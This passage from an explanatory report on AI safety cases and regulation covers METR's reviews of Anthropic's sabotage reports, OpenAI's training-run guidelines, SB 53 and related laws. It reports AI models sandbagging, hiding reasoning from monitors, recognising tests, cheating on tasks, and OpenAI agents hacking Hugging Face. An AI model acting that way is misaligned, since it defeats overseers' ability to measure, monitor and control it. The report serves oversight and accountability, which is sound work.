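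The 10% bound also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. It applies to the model with the tools and instructions it had in the test. If customers later build better tools, the success rate might rise to 30% without making the original calculation wrong. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a real example. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that very expensive software, such as a system that takes a vote over 1,000 answers, could make the model reliable at many hour-long programming tasks. METR added that this would be impractical and that the model would probably still be far from capable of serious sabotage.

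One remedy is to leave a margin. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once users go beyond that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

Unrepresentative tasks can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose the thirty attempts were six tries at each of five mock networks, and the result depends entirely on the network. The company then has five independent results, not thirty, and the upper bound rises from about 10% to 45%. The model's failures are also less reassuring if the mock networks are better defended than those of real hospitals, and more reassuring if they are easier to attack.

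The model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic considered this unlikely to help with most strategic goals, because a model that seems unreliable gets less work and fewer opportunities to cause trouble. METR disagreed, since a misaligned model might gain by hiding its abilities and waiting for a better opportunity. Once reviewers take this possibility seriously, an argument that the model is unable to cause harm also needs some evidence that the model is trustworthy.

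### From draft to acceptance

The developer usually drafts the safety case because its staff know the system best, but they are also the people who most want it to pass. Buhl and colleagues therefore describe a separate stage in which an internal or external reviewer examines the argument before it goes to a decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. At Anthropic, the internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team does some of this work. The executives who decide on release then accept the case or send it back.

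A safety case should remain accepted only as long as its assumptions hold. Reasons to reopen it can include a new tool, wider access, a serious incident, or a mistake found in a test that had looked sound.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small internal deployment in which a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

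Sometimes a company changes its description of the evidence without changing the model. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later, it clarified that its staff had tested the monitoring system by attacking one key component, not the full system. This matters to readers who rely on the monitoring argument. Anthropic listed the correction at the front of the document, where it is easy to find.

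A developer can also reopen a case too late. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post by an outside critic, alleges that the company should have updated its risk analysis earlier because launch partners had access to the model well before 7 April. Anthropic mentions in its update that a small set of outside customers first used the model through a limited research programme. Whether such a programme should trigger a new analysis depends partly on how one reads the policy, and the critic reads it strictly.

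### What METR found in Anthropic's sabotage reports

The best public record of outsiders challenging a safety argument concerns Anthropic's sabotage reports. The company published the first in October 2025, as practice for requirements it might later face under its scaling policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees wrote an internal review of the report, and METR wrote an independent one.

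The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and examined nine ways a model might do lasting damage, such as tampering with safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors. Its case rested on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

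METR began its official review on 20 August. It read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of alignment test data, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of the argument's assumptions. To check the company's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers over its internal chat and let METR contact employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4.

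One item on the checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. If training penalises bad thoughts in that text, the model may learn to leave them out while behaving just as badly. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

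Over several rounds, METR's list shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 minor and 3 significant ones, although a few of the final issues were new. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing them down where a monitor could read them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised alignment tests.

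METR repeated the exercise in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR the report on 11 February, answered questions on more than two dozen points, received a draft review on 25 February and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion, which was again that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR marked its position as "Uncertain" on one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

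Part of METR's doubt came from bad behaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found five runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and nineteen in which Opus 4.6 did. It used different equipment and detection methods for the two models, so the comparison is rough. METR didn't think cheating on programming tasks proved that there was a hidden plan, but it wondered what else the tests had missed.

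The other large disagreement was about the model's ability. Anthropic had relied mainly on its staff survey, reporting that none of 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR compared this with the model's system card and found that three of the 16 had first said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misread the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up may have pressured them to change their minds. It couldn't tell how much without a fuller description of the process.

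METR also changed its view after Anthropic said in private correspondence that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse on it than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments. This reaction seems right, and it illustrates why a reviewer needs to see more than the finished report.

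Anthropic's revisions allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. But Anthropic could veto publication of the review, a power METR wants to limit in future to removing sensitive information. METR said it had reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model, and that this didn't affect its main conclusions.

METR also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence for the next decision, but it could not have supported the original launch because such evidence is only available after a launch.

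A later review was harsher. *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would automate research with catastrophic results. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. This finding doesn't show that the model was dangerous, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to amend the public version as the two had discussed.

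### OpenAI's safety cases for training

METR reviewed arguments about models that Anthropic had already released. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies make such arguments earlier, before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal groups its guidelines under technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

Many of the technical measures deal with what training might teach a model by accident. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up their training tasks, so that a model earns no reward for exploiting a loophole. They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that would block the run. The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its chain of thought,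 which would avoid the sort of pressure revealed in METR's review of Opus 4.

OpenAI also wants developers to assume that some of this will fail. They should use partly trained versions of the model to look for ways out of the sandbox, and fix any gaps these find. They should record agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, including models and careless engineers. A monitor should watch the run live and alert the person on call.

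IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case for a training run. Each should be able to veto the run, whereas in OpenAI's release procedure advisers recommend and the chief executive decides. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. The developer should also be able to trace where it used a misaligned model's output, for example to grade another model, and undo the effects.

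A head of safety with a veto doesn't have to persuade a committee. But the veto would be weaker if they feared losing their job for using it, and the text as reported doesn't cover that risk.

OpenAI already did some of this before it published the guidelines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that automated investigators were examining suspicious actions in all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs that gave tools to models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff couldn't rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

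OpenAI put other parts of the proposal into practice in the autumn. In September it was still working on a framework, but IT之家 reported that the company had begun to carry out the recommendations. By November, after pausing training, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process, and it was running frontier training without live internet access. It is less clear whether the individual vetoes and the link to performance reviews are in force.

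The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a completed safety case for a training run wouldn't settle whether employees or customers may use the model, which would then have access to real email accounts and money. Outside assessors will test some of the claims such cases depend on, including the answer to Apollo's question of whether training rewarded subversion.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether even full implementation would be enough, but thought it would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was. In December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested extending the principle to other developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are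 about to pass an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this.

### Paperwork, bias and borrowed methods

Safety cases have failed in older industries. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after thirty years of service, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

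METR's reliance on a few weeks of uneventful use is a mild form of the same reasoning, but METR said openly how much its confidence depended on that evidence and kept asking questions. The Anthropic reviews clearly had an effect, since a reviewer's question exposed a mistake about training and the company rewrote parts of its argument. Still, the main conclusion did not change in any round of either sabotage review. One would expect this if the models were in fact safe enough, but also if the authors had settled on the answer first.

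Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made confirmation bias a central concern of *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). This is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to do this even when they are honest. Leveson recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

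Anthropic's staff survey illustrates why. The company questioned the five people whose answers were alarming, and all five changed to reassuring ones. If it had questioned the eleven who were never worried just as closely, one or two of them might have become worried.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance, but they argue that explicit reasoning helps developers and outsiders find the weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues proposed adding a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases wanted them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason to be cautious about the format, but it doesn't weaken the argument for giving somebody the job of arguing against the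 safety case.

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that AI developers borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In aviation, engineers begin with hazards while they are still designing the aircraft, and keep the safety case up to date until the aircraft goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of many decisions made throughout that process, and tests are one part of the argument. The three argue that AI safety cases too often amount to a statement that the developer examined a finished model and found no serious problem.

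Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They also reject a claim by Bowen and co-authors that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling safety case, and point out that military engineers keep reassessing equipment until it is retired.

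In aviation, an engineer chooses the shape of a turbine blade and can calculate how it will behave, but an AI developer often finds out what a model can do only after training it. OpenAI gives this as a reason why its safety cases will struggle to match those of aviation. Developers may therefore have to rely more on testing the finished product than aircraft makers do, however well they document their earlier choices.

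OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the complaint by bringing the safety argument forward into training, but they cover only one stage of training. Feakins and colleagues had already criticised a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that decisions at one stage affect all the others. A company could write a sound case for reinforcement learning and another for release, and still miss a problem that arises only from the combination.

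There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there are few empirical studies and rare disasters are hard to study. How well a safety case works may depend heavily on the organisation that writes it. Feakins and colleagues think a safe organisation matters more as models become more powerful and harder to understand. They dispute a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. On their view, the safety case for the imagined launch should include evidence that an engineer who finds a troubling result late can get it to the reviewers in time.

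## What do legal duties change inside the company?

For years safety frameworks were voluntary, and a company that ignored its own risked little beyond bad publicity. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Each company still chooses its own tests and decides how much risk is too much, but the law requires it to do what its framework says. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to read every sentence of the framework before it is published.

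### What California requires

The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the framework to cover ten subjects. Most of them, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, are familiar from the voluntary frameworks. But a company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the procedures. An advisory group that the chief executive can overrule would seem to satisfy this, as long as the framework describes it accurately.

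The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

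Much of the new work is record-keeping. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved, which it can do in a system card. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

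In the imagined launch, the two break-ins on the practice network would now be a legal matter as well as a technical one. If the system card described the hacking tests but left out the late result, the company might have broken the law against materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would have a defence if it had acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. An engineer's email saying the second break-in probably didn't count would support that defence. The company would lose the defence if someone had emailed colleagues asking them to keep the result quiet until after launch.

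Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the narrow definition of an incident, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

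In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI then asked for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

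Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, but the attorney general could allege many violations.

Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents get special protection. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The special protection doesn't cover telling a journalist, so how much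 it would help people in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October would depend on what they had disclosed and to whom.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the person who reported each month on its investigation, and every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This may be one of the law's more useful provisions, because a worried tester can reach the directors without an executive first deciding that the matter is worth the directors' time.

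### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. These duties are mandatory, but a company can choose to show that it meets them by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each covered model that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must also make different people responsible for managing risk, overseeing it and checking the work. It must file a first report on a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

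A company that breaks the Act's rules on these models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code's signatories commit not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. The EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it will require developers to publish a framework, but it will give them only 72 hours to report a safety incident once they determine that one has happened. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Employees will rely largely on New York's general labour law, which already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

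Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit requirement. California requires a company to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but doesn't require it to hire an auditor. An audit can catch a company that skipped its own procedure, even if nobody outside would otherwise have known. It is less useful when the procedure was too weak, unless the auditor may also judge the framework.

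### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the one it keeps under the European code. The older *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company decides on a release, continues alongside it. OpenAI (2026) called the older document "the foundation" of its approach and said it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

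The two documents divide dangers differently. The new one covers the four risks that every signatory to the European code must assess: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* a year earlier, so regulation put a related subject back on its list, though rather weakly. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no tiers for it, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

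The legal document also covers smaller disasters because it uses California's figures, which are far lower than those in the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models used inside the company, where the danger is that a model evades human oversight.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each risk except manipulation. The upper two tiers for hacking closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*. The tiers for loss of control have no counterpart in that framework. A model in tier 2 for loss of control can reliably escape detection across a range of tests, including by hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads its chain of thought. In tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

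If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI may not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk to that level. If the risk is acceptable, staff write a justification and list the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. In the imagined launch, staff might write that the release is acceptable as long as only vetted customers can use the hacking tools. If the sales team later wants to offer those tools to everyone, the reviewers can point to that condition, which the company has already accepted.

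The legal team has more influence over this document than over any single release. Those who can propose changes include the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of preparedness and safety systems, the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. The legal team then runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, and reassesses the whole framework at least once a year. The legal team also decides which factors the yearly assessment considers, such as new laws, new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

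Putting lawyers in charge of the text makes sense when one careless sentence can become a violation, but they will ask whether the company can keep a promise before they ask whether the promise would prevent a disaster. OpenAI's most definite commitments are mostly deadlines, and several match deadlines in the law or the European code. The wording is looser where the company had more freedom. For example, OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" ask outside experts for advice.

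### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public argument about whether a company had broken SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High for cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was acting as a precaution.

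OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires protection against misalignment for models with High hacking ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put that protection in place before deployment.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra protection only when a High rating for hacking came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had clarified its meaning in the report released with the model. The company's tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

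Both readings require the protection if a model is High for hacking and also autonomous, and neither requires it if the model is not High. They differ only for a model that is High but not autonomous, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. The case therefore depends on which reading of the framework is correct and whether the model actually lacked autonomy.

The Midas Project also challenged OpenAI on autonomy, noting that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. It had treated the model as High for hacking without being able to prove that it was, but on autonomy it treated the lack of a positive result as enough to leave out a safeguard. Its evidence on autonomy may have been much stronger, but the wording of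 the framework didn't require OpenAI to show that.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation appears to have followed.

A framework should state every condition for a safeguard. If two conditions must both hold, the framework should join them with "and". It should also specify what happens when nobody can measure one of them. The imagined company could, for example, let no more than fifty employees use a model rated High for hacking until the misalignment monitor is working. It could waive this limit for a model that lacks long-range autonomy, but only if the model had stayed below a specified score on a specified test. If there were no valid test,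 the limit would still apply.

The rule should also name who interprets it and require them to publish the interpretation before it affects a launch. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the report on the model whose launch depended on it, so outsiders had no chance to object in advance. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material modification of its framework, but it is unclear whether a clarification counts as a modification. A company could gradually change what its rules mean without announcing a new version.

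In September the Midas Project made another allegation, this time about the May framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version, or Astra. OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance, and that the legal document shows how its existing practices correspond to particular regulations.

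This defence works better for hacking than for loss of control. A reader who learns that Astra is Critical for hacking can work out that it belongs in about the third tier. But the *Preparedness Framework* has no category for loss of control, so nobody can work out that tier from a system card. OpenAI could cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable", which seems to leave it some choice about whether to use tiers. The law, though, separately requires summaries of the assessments a company makes under its framework, and it would be odd if a company could avoid publishing a result by calling its own method optional.

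### Leverage for reviewers, or better paperwork?

The case for these laws is that they let reviewers cite a legal requirement as well as their own judgement. Without one, a safety engineer who wants ten more days is asking a favour of colleagues who have promised customers a date. If the company's published framework requires a valid test before release, the engineer can instead ask the general counsel to confirm in writing that the company may launch without one, which a general counsel will hesitate to do. It is hard to know how often this happens because such exchanges rarely become public.

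Outsiders already use the published rules in a similar way. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin asked whether the model involved had met OpenAI's own definition of Critical, and whether the company would put the matching safeguards in place before continuing (Fortune, 2026). He could be that specific only because OpenAI had published the definition.

The other benefit of legal duties is the records they produce. Bonta told Reuters, in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), that his office was building a programme for AI accountability, and in September he served a subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The California Attorney General's Office says in its November lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that its count of loss-of-control incidents came from OpenAI.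 Such a number is hard for the public to get any other way. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents and supplied mostly public material and redacted messages.

California is suing OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the lawsuit's caption doesn't cite SB 53. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus court orders and the surrender of profits. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it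 was working constructively with the attorney general. No court had ruled on the claims by 17 November. If the state wins, a company's public statements about safety could be costly even where SB 53 doesn't apply.

Sceptics expect companies to improve their documents more than their decisions. Research in sociology explains how that could happen without anyone lying. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. When a structure gets in the way, the organisation tends to keep it but let actual practice diverge from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts because people avoid close inspection and assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing the job properly. In an AI company, for example, the review board might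 meet every week and keep thorough minutes while the launch date is decided in a different meeting.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights legislation. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that because the law left compliance vague, employers created anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures that made their commitment visible but left managers much of their freedom, a response known as symbolic compliance. In later work, she and her colleagues argued that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define the law that governed them.

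SB 53 is open to this because it lets companies write the standard from the start. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project complains that companies are graded against standards they wrote themselves, and that these standards are largely inadequate. The group campaigns on this subject and reads the documents strictly, but the incentive it describes is real. The Codex dispute was possible because OpenAI had promised a particular safeguard for a particular rating. Lawyers across the industry could see that a company whose framework promised only "appropriate measures" would have been much harder to accuse.

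Still, the law makes it harder for a company to quietly replace firm commitments with vague ones. Companies must describe their thresholds, and a company that deletes a firm promise must normally publish the new text and a reason within 30 days. The employers Edelman studied faced no such requirement for their grievance procedures. SB 53 also goes beyond formal procedures by protecting the people who do the testing, since they know whether the review meetings decide anything.

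The evidence so far suggests that these laws have helped outsiders more than reviewers, because they give watchdogs specific texts to compare with a company's conduct. It is much less clear whether reviewers now win more arguments before a launch. The small fines alone are unlikely to change an executive's mind, but the European penalties could if the Commission uses them.

### The White House accord

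The federal government has preferred promises to legal duties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should test the same controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the reports from the internal team and the outside reviewer.

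This arrangement resembles the internal audit of a bank, where the people who check a control are not the people who run it. SB 53 requires no such separation, so the accord's terms go further, but they are voluntary. The accord carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

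If a signatory copied its promises into the framework it publishes in California, it would be legally required to keep them or publish its reasons for removing them.

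## Why does safety review take so long?

A project can spend months in safety review even if reviewers work on it for only a few days. In Hadley and colleagues' interviews, approval times ranged from almost nothing to more than a year. During that time, a test may be running, engineers may be fixing a fault, or the file may be waiting for someone to read it. Legal requirements have also added documents to write and people to read them. Companies publish little about how much time each of these causes takes, which matters because the remedies differ, and hiring more reviewers, for example, won't make a slow experiment finish sooner.

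### Where the time goes

Some tests are slow no matter how many people work on them. OpenAI may need custom datasets, extra model training and outside experts to find out what a determined criminal could do with a model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. More computers will speed up the automated tests, but not a laboratory study in which people have to grow cells.

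A bad test result starts a second round of work. If testers find that a banned customer can come back under a new name, engineers have to change the sign-up process, someone has to retest it, and reviewers have to read a new report. A fix to the model itself takes longer to check because staff must decide which earlier results still apply.

People also lose time working out what the rules require. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's safety policy, wrote in February 2026 that staff had disagreed about what one of its security standards meant. Some thought even a skilled employee with authorised access to the model weights should be unable to steal them, while others were aiming for something much easier. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that information about safety procedures was scattered: "I could never really tell what we had promised". Reviewers can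 then spend a week arguing about whether a project has passed without learning anything new about it.

All of this causes more delay when review starts late. The imagined company reran its hacking test three weeks before launch, so a ten-day repair takes up nearly half of the remaining time. Six months earlier, the same repair would have delayed almost nobody, because the rest of the work could have continued. Reviewers look slow when a project reaches them late, even if they take no longer than usual.

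### A queue and six signatures

Waiting for a reviewer can take far longer than the review, and the wait grows suddenly as the team approaches its limit. Suppose a team can finish 10 reviews a month. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

1 / (reviews the team can finish per month − reviews that arrive per month).

If a team can review 10 cases a month and 8 arrive, each case takes an average of 1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 months, or about two weeks, including the wait. If 9.5 arrive, the average rises to 1 / (10 − 9.5) = 2 months. With less than a fifth more cases, the average time quadruples, although the work on each case still averages three days.

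The model assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that the team reviews them one at a time in order. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The model also assumes that nobody withdraws a case and that the queue has settled into its long-run pattern. Real launches often bunch before a conference or the end of a quarter, which lengthens waits, while more uniform review times would shorten them. If every review took exactly three days, the averages would fall to about nine days and one month, but they would still rise sharply near full capacity.

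In this example, the review team needs some idle time to keep the queue short, though a manager who sees it busy 95% of the time may think it is the right size. If 9.5 cases arrive each month, adding a part-time reviewer to raise the team's capacity from 10 cases a month to 11 would cut the average wait for a decision from two months to about 20 days.

Signatures cause a different problem. Suppose six offices must sign in turn, perhaps security, privacy, legal, safety, communications and finance, and each signs on time in 90% of cases. The chance that all six are on time is

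0.9^6 ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

When a project needs signatures from six offices, each office can accurately report that it is rarely late, even though nearly half of all projects have at least one late signature. For all six to sign on time in 90% of projects, each would have to be on time more than 98% of the time.

This calculation assumes that each office is late independently of the others. If all six tend to be late on the same projects, for instance because the paperwork was poor, the true figure could be as high as 90%. The calculation also treats any late signature as a missed target, though a later office may be able to make up the time.

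If six offices each have a week to review a project, having them work at the same time instead of one after another cuts the planned time from six weeks to one. But the lawyers would no longer see the security team's findings before they sign, and if one office demands a change, the other five may have already approved the old version. A company could have the offices work in parallel and then ask them only whether the final changes affect their part.

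Outside evaluations can also need company approval. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that the team was checking for confidential information, not approving METR's conclusions about risk.

### What compliance cost Anthropic

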